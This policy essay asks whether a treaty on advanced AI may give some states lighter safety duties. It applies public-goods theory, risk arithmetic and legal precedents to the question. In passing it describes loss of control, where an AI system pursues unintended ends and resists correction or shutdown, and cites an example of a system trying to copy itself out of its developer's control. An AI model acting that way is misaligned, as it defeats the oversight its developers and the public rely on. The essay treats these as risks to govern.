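# Whether differentiated obligations suit weakest-link and single-actor risks from advanced AI

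## What differentiated duties are, and how global public goods differ

International agreements often include differentiated obligations, which are duties that are lighter, later or otherwise different for some states. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, only developed countries accepted targets for their greenhouse gas emissions. A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could similarly require strict safety testing, licensing and inspection in some states and less, or nothing yet, in others. But may a treaty give any state lighter safety duties if one careless developer, in any country, could build a system that causes a catastrophe for everyone?

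The answer depends on what kind of good safety is. A global public good benefits all countries, none of them can be excluded from it, and one country's use leaves no less for the others. The economist Scott Barrett, in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of star-gazing. One person's enjoyment of a meteor shower takes nothing from another's, and when the lights on the ground are dimmed, everyone sees better, including people who did nothing to dim them. A country that benefits whether or not it contributes has a reason to leave the contributing to others, which economists call free-riding. Governments overcome free-riding within their own countries through compulsion, such as taxes, conscription and regulation. No world government can compel states, which choose whether to join treaties, so Barrett concludes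 that any arrangement among them has to be self-enforcing.

Protection against an AI catastrophe fits the definition if the catastrophe would be global. The two risks considered here are loss of control and catastrophic misuse. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues ends that its developers and operators did not intend, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. In catastrophic misuse, people deliberately use a capable system to do mass harm, for example by designing a pathogen. People disagree about how likely either is, and the question about duties assumes that at least one is possible. Protection against many other AI harms does not fit the definition. If a bank's software refuses loans to applicants of one ethnic group, the victims live where the bank does business, and their own government can forbid the practice. Lax rules in a neighbouring country may harm people there,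 but they do not undo that protection.

The scope should also stay narrow because people disagree about which outcomes are good. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, objected that Barrett had stretched the concept of a public good to cover contested aims such as human rights and bans on cloning. For Anomaly, the concept is appealing because it applies to outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. Avoiding a disaster that would kill people in every country surely meets that test, but a treaty clause that adopted one bloc's view of acceptable speech would not, so an argument for common duties based on public goods would not apply to it.

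### Barrett's five types

Barrett mainly argues that public goods differ in how countries' efforts produce them, and that remedies that work for one kind fail for another. His *Why Cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes five types. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduced his summary table from the book's 2010 edition.

A single best effort good, which Barrett elsewhere calls best shot, depends on whichever country or coalition does the most. His examples are asteroid defence, knowledge, peacekeeping, suppressing a disease outbreak at its source, and geoengineering. Polio vaccines are another example. A private American foundation funded the research with American patients in mind, and health workers now use the vaccines around the world. Most countries contributed nothing, but this made no difference to the vaccines. AI Impacts thinks countries are likely to supply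 such goods, since at least one will usually find it worthwhile to do so alone. Anomaly is less confident, because the leaders of each capable country would still prefer another country to pay.

The supply of a weakest link good depends on the country that contributes least. Disease eradication is the standard case. A virus must be gone from nature everywhere to count as eradicated, so one country's failure undoes the work of the others. Barrett also lists preventing drug resistance, securing nuclear materials, and vessel reflagging, in which shipowners re-register their ships in another state, often one with easier rules. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, he adds defence against bioterrorism, since a pathogen released in any country would endanger every other. Of all his examples, this comes closest to a single-actor risk, a harm to everyone that one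 developer or state could cause alone, whatever the others do. Each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own precautions and cannot count on others to stop an attack, so it will tend to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

The same chapter describes a case where a gap in one country's duties put the world at risk. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out, the Chinese authorities kept it secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the globe. They broke no reporting rule, because the International Health Regulations then in force required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

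Aggregate effort goods depend on the sum of what all countries do. Barrett's examples are climate change mitigation and protection of the ozone layer. Anomaly places these goods in the middle of a spectrum that runs from goods needing one country to goods needing all. Anomaly's examples are Monaco and Montenegro, which emit too little to have much effect on the climate, so mitigation can succeed without them, but polio eradication requires every country. Mitigation can also partly succeed, with a shortfall leaving the world somewhat warmer, while eradication is all-or-nothing. Even for an aggregate effort, giving some countries lighter duties has a drawback. Countries that cut pollution raise their own industries' costs, which shifts some of the polluting production to countries that do not. Barrett calls this effect trade leakage.

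Countries supply a mutual restraint good by refraining from certain acts, such as using, spreading or testing nuclear weapons, or carrying out certain biotechnology research. Coordination goods require countries to do the same thing, as with standards for measuring time, for oil tankers or for cars. Countries have little temptation to cheat on these. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 because its neighbours drove on the right, and it did not need a treaty to make the change.

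Barrett's table then takes up three practical points for each type.

| Type | Do countries need to cooperate? | Do they need to share costs? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | In many cases, to decide what to do and who pays | Yes, if several countries supply the good together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | Yes, to set minimum standards for all | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
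| Aggregate effort | Yes, to settle what each country must do | Yes, with industrialised countries helping developing ones | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Yes, to agree on what nobody may do | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Yes, to choose a common standard | No | No, but enough countries must take part |

Only the entries on cost distinguish rich states from poor ones. Barrett expects rich countries to help poor ones with aggregate efforts, shared financing only "in some cases" for weakest links, and none for mutual restraint. The last is presumably because a country doesn't need a grant to refrain from testing a bomb, though it may need one to check that nobody on its territory breaks the promise. The weakest-link entry is more surprising, because rich countries would seem to have strong reason to pay for the poorest country's success if its failure ruins the result for everybody.

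The smallpox campaign suggests why the entry is qualified. In his account for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett reports that the poor countries where the disease persisted met two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. About $100 million came from outside, while the benefits to the world were roughly $1.35 billion a year. Yet Barrett calls the voluntary part of the outside money "miserly", and the programme nearly failed. Some of the countries lacked the means to finish the job. So "in some cases" may mean only that weak links differ in whether they can afford to do their part.

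Barrett's exception on enforcement depends on the incentives of the last country to act. Suppose that every country but one has eliminated a disease. If the last country gains by eliminating it too, because it can then stop vaccinating, it will do so voluntarily once it trusts the others, and coordination is enough. Barrett thinks smallpox was like this. If the last country would still rather save its money, the others have to make it comply, and the problem becomes a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting although all would be better off if none did. Treaties are awkward in the second situation because they bind only the states that join, and a weakest-link good may need every state. Barrett's table therefore leaves ordinary treaties out of its entry for weakest links and lists customary law, UN Security Council resolutions, and consensus in the World Health Assembly,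 whose regulations bind each member state that does not expressly reject them.

The five types in the typology overlap, which limits what can be inferred from it. Single best effort, weakest link and aggregate effort describe how the efforts of different countries combine, whereas mutual restraint and coordination describe what the countries have to do. Barrett treats the ozone layer both as an aggregate effort and as a case of gain through mutual restraint. A ban on dangerous pathogen research is a form of mutual restraint, but it is also a weakest-link good if a single breach could start a pandemic. The case for lighter duties depends on whether one breach causes a small part of the harm or all of it, which cannot be determined from the label "mutual restraint". AI safety may also span several types. AI Impacts put its technical problems under single best effort and the temptation to seize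 the benefits for one country under mutual restraint.

The other limit is that no column covers differences in duty. Barrett comes closest when he writes that weakest-link goods call for universal minimum standards. Such standards allow any number of states to have heavier duties, but no state to fall below the minimum.

### Ways of treating states differently

Most differentiated treaties rest on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), under which all states share responsibility for a problem but owe different duties according to their contribution to it and their capacity to deal with it. The Rio Declaration stated the principle in 1992, and the climate treaties made it part of their operative text. *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) examines how the International Court of Justice interpreted it in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The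 court based differentiation on a state's historical and current emissions, its present capabilities, and its national circumstances, including its economic and social development. It also said that a state's status as developed or developing can change over time. In the court's view, the principle creates no new obligations but helps interpret existing ones, and two judges warned that it does not excuse states from meeting them.

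Contribution and capacity are reasonable grounds for dividing a burden, but they do not measure how much damage a lapse in a state with lighter duties could do. This omission matters little in climate policy, because the states with the best claim to lighter duties have also emitted very little. Rajamani quotes figures from the court showing that the least developed countries produced 0.4 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while developed countries produced 57 per cent. Past emissions are only a rough guide to future ones, but a country with few factories does not quickly become a large emitter. With a single-actor risk, a small past contribution may not mean a small capacity for harm. A state could have contributed nothing to the danger and have little money to spend on supervision, and so deserve a lighter duty on both counts,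 yet still be where a careless developer works.

Much therefore depends on where in a treaty the different treatment occurs. A treaty can vary the content of the duty, as Kyoto did by setting emissions targets only for developed countries. The 2015 Paris Agreement does this more softly, requiring every party to prepare a national contribution but letting each choose its own. The same wording can also require different things of different states. The court held that all states must use due diligence to prevent serious environmental harm, and that this demands more of a state with greater means. A treaty on AI could similarly oblige all states to supervise developers diligently but expect much less of a small ministry than of a large one.

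States can also owe identical duties by different deadlines. A treaty might require every party to license the training of powerful models, some within one year and the rest within five. Until the later deadline, the treaty gives no more protection against developers in the late states than if it exempted those states. Whether the delay is tolerable depends on a forecast of how soon developers there could reach a dangerous level of capability, not on fairness.

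Differentiated support, by contrast, is money, training, technology or access that some states receive so that they can meet a duty that is the same for all. Rajamani lists finance, technology and capacity-building among the areas in which the Paris Agreement treats parties differently. Under amendments to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, developing countries were paid the agreed extra cost of complying. Helping a poorer state meet a safety standard does not lower that standard for anyone, provided that the help arrives and works.

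Lastly, a treaty can give states different shares of the benefits, meaning access to advanced systems, the computing power that runs them, or the income they generate. AI Impacts argued that an agreement among the states able to build superintelligent AI should mandate proper safety measures and ensure that all of humanity shares the benefits fairly. Unequal shares could compensate a state for accepting a strict duty or giving up a line of development it might have pursued, but, like support, they leave the duty itself equal.

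Some rules affect states differently without naming any. A standard for oil tankers can apply to every country and require nothing of a landlocked one without a merchant fleet. The counterpart in AI is the capability threshold, a level of computing power or model ability above which a rule applies, wherever the activity takes place. If a treaty required a licence for any training run above a set amount of computation, the same text would bind every party, but in practice only the few with developers at that level would have to do anything. Such a rule does not exempt poor states or late starters. A developer in any member country comes under the rule as soon as it crosses the threshold, although the government there may have no agency able to detect this.

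The designers of an AI treaty have four main options for assigning safety duties. They can give every state the same duties, to keep dangerous work from moving to a regulatory haven, a state whose lighter rules attract developers. They can place heavier duties on the states that host frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, since those states do most to create the risk and have the most means to reduce it. They can rely on a few capable states to supply safety for everyone, much as one country could deflect an asteroid on behalf of all. Or they can write one rule for all states that applies only above a capability threshold.

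## What a lighter duty does to overall safety under each type

How much protection the world loses when a treaty lets one state do less depends on how the efforts of different states combine. For three of Barrett's types, economists write this as a formula. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to an article he had published two years before, expressed the weakest link as a minimum. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, set the minimum beside a sum and a maximum. If x₁ stands for the effort of the first state, x₂ for that of the second and so on up to xₙ, and X for the amount of the good that everyone enjoys, then:

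- for an aggregate effort, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- for a weakest link, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest of the efforts
- for a single best effort, X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest of them.

Varian illustrates the formulas with the defence of a city. The strength of a single wall may depend on the sum of all the builders' work. If the wall varies in height, its lowest point may decide whether the city holds. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

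Suppose a treaty requires 10 units of effort from each of three states, then lets one of them stop at 4. Under the sum, the total falls from 30 to 24, a loss of one-fifth. Under the maximum, nothing changes, because two states still supply 10. Under the minimum, the good falls from 10 to 4, and 6 of the 10 units supplied by each of the other two states achieve nothing. Hirshleifer also allowed for cases between the sum and the minimum, in which a good is more or less of a weakest link. He ranked the efforts from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. Under the sum, every weight is one, and under the minimum, only the smallest effort has any weight. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the lighter duty would reduce the good from 17.5 to 11.5, or by about a third.

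Varian, writing about computer security, also worked out who should make the effort when costs differ between parties. If safety depends on the sum of efforts or on the highest effort, the party with the lowest costs should do everything. If it depends on the lowest effort, all should do the same amount, since effort above the lowest level has no effect. When efforts add up, the best penalty is a fine on the party that can prevent failure most cheaply. When the lowest effort decides the result, a court has to set a standard of care and make anyone who falls below it pay for the damage. Unequal costs are therefore a reason for unequal duties in the first case but not in the second, though they still affect how high the common standard should be. The best level in Varian's model balances everyone's costs against everyone's benefits, so one party with very high costs lowers the best standard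 for all.

Without a court, the result under the minimum rule depends on the party that gains least relative to its costs. Larger groups are less reliable because they are more likely to include a party with unusually high costs. If all the parties were identical, their number would make no difference, but they might still settle on low effort. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) report in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* that players in laboratory versions of the game usually fail to coordinate on high effort. However, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found less free-riding under the minimum rule than under the other two.

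### When one actor is enough

The formulas describe efforts, but the worry about AI is about risk. Suppose for the moment that the world's risk equals the risk in the most dangerous state, and define safety as the chance that no catastrophe happens. If three states carry risks of 1, 2 and 5 per cent, the world's risk is 5 per cent and its safety is 95 per cent. The states' own safety levels are 99, 98 and 95 per cent, so the world's safety equals the lowest of them. In general, 1 − max(r₁, …, rₙ) = min(1 − r₁, …, 1 − rₙ), where r₁ is the first state's risk. Under this assumption, safety is a weakest-link good when any one state can cause the harm.

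But one actor can also be enough to produce a benefit, and then the others can be exempt from duties. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could be beneficial or harmful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the average temperature falls by almost 1°. If the cooling does more good than harm, it is a single best effort, which is how Barrett's table classifies geoengineering, and the other nineteen nations could have had no duties without affecting the result. If it is harmful on balance, the nineteen didn't prevent the harm by abstaining, and a rule against the project would have had to bind all twenty.

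AI development has the same ambiguity, because a single laboratory might be enough to discover how to verify that a system is safe or to train a system that nobody can control. One therefore has to know which of these outcomes is at issue before deciding what duties developers should have.

A single actor can also block a benefit that requires everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues cite a Norse myth in which the god Baldr will be released from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. They note that the mathematics is the same as for a harm that one actor can cause, with the sign reversed. Their other examples include vetoes in the UN Security Council and treaties that take effect only when every signatory has ratified them. Anyone who wants the same AI duties for all states should probably avoid such a ratification rule, because one reluctant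 state could keep the duties from binding any state.

### When separate risks add up

If danger is measured by the maximum across states, a world with one state at 5 per cent comes out exactly as safe as a world with fifty such states. That can't be right if a developer in each of the fifty could cause the catastrophe independently of the others.

If the first state has a probability p₁ of causing a catastrophe, it has a probability 1 − p₁ of not causing one. When the risks are independent, the probability that no state causes a catastrophe is the product of these numbers, and the probability that at least one does is

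P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For two states at 5 per cent each, this gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 per cent. When all the risks are small, P is close to their sum. Cutting any state's risk by one percentage point then cuts the world's risk by nearly one point, so each state contributes to the world's risk in proportion to its own.

This makes AI safety look less like disease eradication and more like climate policy, with risk in place of emissions. It also makes the number of actors matter. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal paper in favor of requiring AI companies to buy insurance, argues that one careless developer could ruin the whole industry, that most of the loss would fall on its competitors, and that a catastrophic error becomes more likely as more developers enter. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the number of actors in AI development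 as large and growing.

Bostrom and colleagues arrived at the same formula with a model in which several well-meaning agents consider an action that would do more harm than good. Each agent estimates the action's value with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of these errors below zero, a single agent will wrongly act about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about half. They call this the unilateralist's curse. The agents' estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic agent decides for all. Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a few rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm.

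The curse is a reason for an AI treaty to impose common duties even if no state is reckless. Bostrom and colleagues observe that obeying national laws does not remove the curse when an action affects the whole world, because the nation that views the action most favourably is the most likely to permit it. If a treaty let a group of states judge for themselves which systems are too dangerous to build, the most optimistic government among them would in effect decide for everyone.

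They propose that actors in this position should become less willing to act alone. The actors can pool their information, hold a vote and respect the result, or each demand stronger evidence than they would if nobody else had the choice. Under one set of assumptions, an agent that shares the choice with one other should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and with four agents the threshold rises to 1. They also describe a collective pause that began in 1974, when American microbiologists stopped research that combined DNA from different organisms, by agreement, until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 had settled on guidelines.

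However, people who defied the consensus of their day have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved history on balance, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of their paper, builds on that concession. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions usually contain the damage. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug molecule does little harm, because a long series of later tests will expose the side effects. Armstrong also thinks that most cities could afford to alter the climate, but doubts that one would start to do so over the world's objections, because governments are used to negotiating about such things. He thinks the curse matters most where disasters are rare but extreme, regulation is weak and the technology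 is new, and he cites future AI as meeting all three conditions. This seems the right way to limit the argument, because mavericks earned their good record in fields where others could later correct their errors, and that record is weak evidence about errors that nobody could reverse.

### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented figures shows how much a lighter duty could reduce overall safety. The figures have to be invented because estimates of the risk differ enormously even for the whole world, and dividing any of them among states would be guesswork. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI risk and economic growth, cites forecasters on the website Metaculus, who on average put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with about 3 percentage points due to AI. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for AI is about 10 per cent, while the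 study gives less than 0.01 per cent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

Suppose that two states host frontier developers and that each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. Another 190 states have a 0.01 per cent chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9999¹⁹⁰, or 88.6 per cent, which leaves a risk of 11.4 per cent. The table compares this with three other situations. Its last column gives the highest risk in any one state, which would be the world's risk if global safety depended only on the least safe state.

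| Situation | World's risk if states' risks are independent | Highest risk in any one state |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 11.4% | 5% |
| The two frontier states cut their risk to 1% each | 3.8% | 1% |
| The two cut their risk, but a reckless developer moves to an exempt state and raises its risk to 5% | 8.6% | 5% |
| The two cut their risk, nobody moves, and the other 190 halve theirs | 2.9% | 1% |

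A treaty that binds only the two frontier states works well as long as every developer stays where it is. If one moves to an exempt state, nearly two-thirds of the safety improvement is lost. Preventing that move improves safety by 4.8 percentage points, about five times the 0.9 points gained by halving the risk in all 190 other states.

The world's risk would be the same 8.6 per cent if the treaty covered 189 of the 190 states and exempted one, provided that the developer could work in the exempt state. Risks of accidents add up across states, so a small risk in a small state makes a small difference. But a developer that wants to avoid the rules looks for the state where they are lightest, and a thief who wants a copy of a dangerous model tries the least secure data centre first. When somebody can choose the weakest point, the risk is a weakest-link problem and the minimum is the right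 formula.

The result depends on the example's assumption that the move is certain. If the move had only a one-in-five chance of happening, preventing it would be worth about the same as halving the 190 states' own risk. The example also assumes that the risk in the state the developer left stays at 1 per cent. If the developer had been the only source of danger there, the world's risk after the move would be 7.7 per cent instead of 8.6, which hardly changes the comparison.

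The assumption about the small states matters much more. If each of them carried a risk of 0.05 per cent instead of 0.01, their own effort would reduce the danger as much as closing the haven, and at 0.1 per cent it would reduce it twice as much. Even on the original figures, these 190 states account for about a sixth of the danger before the treaty and about half of what remains once the frontier states have cut their risk. Exempting them therefore matters more, relative to the remaining danger, as the leading states become safer.

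By comparison, if a climate treaty exempts states with 2 per cent of the world's emissions and all the others halve theirs, the world's total falls to 51 per cent of its former level instead of 50. Even if industry then moves to the exempt states and doubles their emissions, the total is only 53 per cent. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* treats such leakage as distinct from free-riding, and the distinction applies to AI as well. An exempt state that carries on as before is a free-rider, but in the AI example it does little damage. The damage comes from the developer that relocates there, which accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, whereas one relocated factory adds very little to the world's emissions.

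The incentives differ too. Barrett notes that if each additional tonne of pollution does more damage than the one before, a state has less reason to cut its pollution when others cut theirs. With independent single-actor risks, a state's precautions become slightly more valuable as other states become safer, because its own lapse is then more likely to decide the outcome. This alone would not persuade a state to pay for precautions that mostly benefit foreigners.

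### If the risks are correlated

The calculation so far assumes that failures in different states are independent, but many developers may rely on the same methods, data or software. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of research on AI safety and AI ethics, cites the concern that AI agents built partly from the same components could share vulnerabilities and fail in the same ways.

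At the extreme, the less dangerous states would fail only when the most dangerous one failed too. The world's risk would then equal the highest risk in any single state, so the pure minimum would be correct and the last column of the table would apply. The developer's move would still raise the world's risk by 4 percentage points. Halving the risk in the 190 small states would not reduce the world's risk at all, because they would never fail alone. At the opposite extreme, no two catastrophes could occur together, so the risks would add and the results would be close to those for independent risks. Closing the haven would then lower the world's risk by about 5 points, and halving the small states' risk would lower it by just under 1. A mixed pattern can make the haven matter less than it does at either extreme. Suppose that the two frontier states never failed together, that the small states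 failed only when one of those two did, and that the relocated developer failed on all of those occasions and some others. The move would then raise the world's risk by 3 points, from 2 to 5 per cent.

Correlation also changes where precautions do the most good. If products worldwide contain the same faulty component, its maker can correct the fault for all of them, and a duty on the maker's home state may achieve more than duties on the 190 states that use the products. Such a duty would not help with a newcomer that trains its own system by other means.

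Failures can also affect one another over time. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers could justify a claim that their systems are safe, considers a company that runs many AI subsystems, any of which might cause a disaster. It calls the formula for independent risks naive here, because the company may notice a failed attempt, such as a system trying to copy itself out of the company's control, and then watch the others more closely. States might likewise learn from one another's near misses, which would make later risks lower than the formula implies. But they can learn only from incidents they hear about. A state whose lighter duties did not include reporting could keep a near miss to itself, as the Chinese authorities did with SARS, and so leave the risk in other states higher than necessary.

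### Which type is AI safety?

Attempts to place AI in the typology have produced different answers. AI Impacts classed it as partly single best effort and partly mutual restraint, considering a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligent systems. It warned that fear of a rival's success could start a race in which governments put speed before safety, and it expected a serious attempt to solve the technical problems only if there was no such race.

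This qualification matters more than the classification, because even if one country discovers a safety technique that everyone can use, each country still has to apply it to its own systems. If a rival in a hurry leaves it out, the discovery does not protect against the rival's system. This account leaves out weakest-link risks, perhaps because the scenario includes only a few governments with large projects and no private developer looking for a lenient host country.

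Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, find elements of all three types that have formulas. They treat the joint development of standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring, which they want wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, are a weakest link. A breakthrough in formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, would be a best shot. They add that work on safety often makes systems more capable as well, a difficulty that asteroid defence doesn't have. A government that makes the breakthrough may therefore prefer to keep it from its competitors, in which case it will protect only that government's country.

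Some of their placements are questionable. Under aggregate effort, they mention developers moving to places with lighter rules, but in the calculation above that movement turns an exemption into a weakest link. Agreeing on a common safety test also looks much like Barrett's coordination goods, where all that matters is that everyone uses the same standard. Still, dividing AI safety into parts seems right, and it largely removes the conflict with AI Impacts, which was classifying different parts.

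*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) divides the risks in a similar way, into destruction caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control over AI systems. A lighter duty for a small state could be very harmful for the first risk, since weak actors might work from anywhere. It would hardly affect the concentration of power, because a small state cannot dominate the others. Its effect on loss of control depends on whether a developer could train a dangerous system in that state.

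So AI safety has no single type, and the effect of a lighter duty depends on the task. The table shows the effect by task for a state that currently has no frontier developer.

| Safety task | How efforts combine | Effect of a lighter duty in such a state |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering a better way to verify that systems are safe | Single best effort | None, if another state makes the discovery and shares it |
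| Testing many existing models for faults | Aggregate effort | Small, in proportion to the testing left undone |
| Not using AI to dominate other states | Mutual restraint | Small, while the state lacks the means |
| Guarding copies of a dangerous model | Weakest link | Large if the state holds a copy, none if it does not |
| Preventing reckless development | Separate risks that add up, but a weakest link if developers can move | Small if nobody moves there, large if a reckless developer does |

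For both guarding and preventing reckless development, the effect of a lighter duty on overall safety depends on facts that can change after the treaty is signed. A company might open a data centre in an exempt state, or store a copy of its model there. A duty based on what the state hosted at signing could then be too light.

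## The case for the same safety duties in every state

If a developer can undo most of what a treaty achieves by moving to one exempt state, the obvious remedy is to exempt nobody. Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection AI, defend this view in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They want AI governance to be as "impermeable" as possible. Efforts to limit climate change add up, they write, but AI governance is "only as good as the worst-governed country, company, or technology". One gap could let in bad actors or start a regulatory race to the bottom, in which governments relax their rules to compete for developers. They therefore want joining the regime to be easy and leaving it to have serious consequences. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), a shorter version for the International Monetary Fund's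 magazine *F&D*, they add that AI spreads so easily that a single defection could let a dangerous model escape.

This is a rather strong form of Barrett's distinction between aggregate efforts and weakest links. Where separate risks add up, the worst-governed country may account for only part of the danger. Their list also includes companies, so a treaty could impose the same duty on every state and still fail because of one badly run company in a well-governed state.

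They also ask for governance that is "targeted, rather than one-size-fits-all", and they want it to differ between risks. Disinformation needs different tools from a system that escapes human control, and voluntary guidance will be enough for some uses. They don't propose that some countries use weaker tools against the same risk, so this is consistent with the demand for impermeability.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the underlying worry more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Among billions of people, a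 few would use it, whatever everyone else wanted. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can do little to prevent crimes, the world can do little to solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary widely.

In such a world, policing in only some countries would fail, because anyone it would have stopped could work in another country. Bostrom considers severe remedies. Every country would need policing that could stop small groups and individuals before they act, and global governance would have to be strong enough to make reluctant states provide it. To show how far such policing might go, he imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag fitted with cameras and microphones.

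Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, and even if it is true, AI may not be a black ball. If a dangerous system takes a large company and billions of dollars to build, governments can watch a few companies. If a small group could build one cheaply, every state would have to watch many more people. So how demanding the common duty must be depends on how much a dangerous system costs to build.

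### From one breach to no exemptions

The argument against lighter duties can be set out as follows:

1. One breach in any state could harm everyone.
2. Developers can choose where they work.
3. A state with a lighter duty would attract the developers that the ordinary duty is meant to stop, and so become a regulatory haven.
4. Therefore no state should have a lighter duty.

The claim that developers can move is more convincing for distributing trained models than for training frontier ones. A trained model is a file, which people can copy and send anywhere. Bremmer and Suleyman mention that Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its release in 2023. Training a frontier model is much harder to move to whichever country has the weakest law. It takes thousands of specialised and expensive chips, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to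 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

However, the amount of equipment needed is falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds every year. With 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, a training run of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would take about two years. If the trend continued for a little over four years, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about a week. Scher and colleagues don't expect a model trained with that much computation to be dangerous with present algorithms, but a dangerous model would also take less equipment to train as algorithms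 improved. A state that seems too small to matter when governments sign a treaty might therefore matter later.

A developer may not have to move to take advantage of an exemption. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Their draft makes each of the three states responsible for preventing its part of any prohibited research. If one state were exempt, the company could try to place the prohibited part there.

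The haven argument also assumes that lighter rules are worth moving for. A developer has to consider staff, electricity and customers as well as regulation, and probably wouldn't leave a country to avoid minor paperwork. It might leave to escape a ban or a year of safety tests. So the argument is strongest against exemptions from expensive duties, which are also the duties that poorer states would most like to avoid.

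Exemptions can be dangerous even if no developers move to the exempt state, because that state's own developers may catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that exempting a state with a strong AI industry would soon defeat the purpose of the pause.

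The argument supports a minimum standard for every state, not identical duties in all respects. It doesn't justify requiring every state to spend the same on safety research, because a state that spends nothing on research doesn't become a haven as a result. The argument also assumes that nobody else can close the haven. A developer's home state could apply its rules to the company's work abroad, or the states where chips are made could refuse to supply the exempt state. If such measures worked reliably, a lighter duty would do little harm. But a treaty that relied on them would depend on a few governments being able to stop every attempt from outside, without help from the state where it was taking place.

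### The seabed opinion

International judges considered the haven argument in a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining. The seabed beyond national jurisdiction belongs to no state, and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declares it the common heritage of mankind. To explore for minerals there, a company needs approval from the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from a state, which has to ensure that the company follows the rules. Freestone (2011), in *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, explains that an applicant has to propose two similar sites. The authority gives it one and reserves the other for itself or for developing states.

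In April 2008 two Pacific island states, Nauru and Tonga, sponsored companies that applied for reserved sites. Freestone gives Nauru's population as under 10,000 and its annual output as $34 million. Nauru had expected to be able to limit its liability for damage its company caused, and in 2010 it asked the authority to have the legal position clarified. It said that, like many developing states, it couldn't mine the seabed itself and had to engage private companies. A state that allows mining on land generally risks only what it already has, such as its own environment, but Nauru argued that a state that sponsored mining in the Area could "face losing more than it actually has". If the liability was that large, it would shut developing states out of an activity in which the convention was meant to include them.

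The authority's council replaced Nauru's specific questions with three general ones about sponsoring states' duties, their liability and the measures they must take. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered them unanimously in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

The Chamber first considered whether developing states were entitled to preferential treatment. The convention promotes their participation "as specifically provided for" in its part on the Area, and the Chamber took these words to exclude any general preference. It found several specific ones, including reserved sites, training, technology transfer, and consideration of their needs when the authority shares out the benefits of mining. It found none in the general provisions on a sponsoring state's responsibilities and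 liability, and concluded that these provisions "apply equally to all sponsoring States, whether developing or developed".

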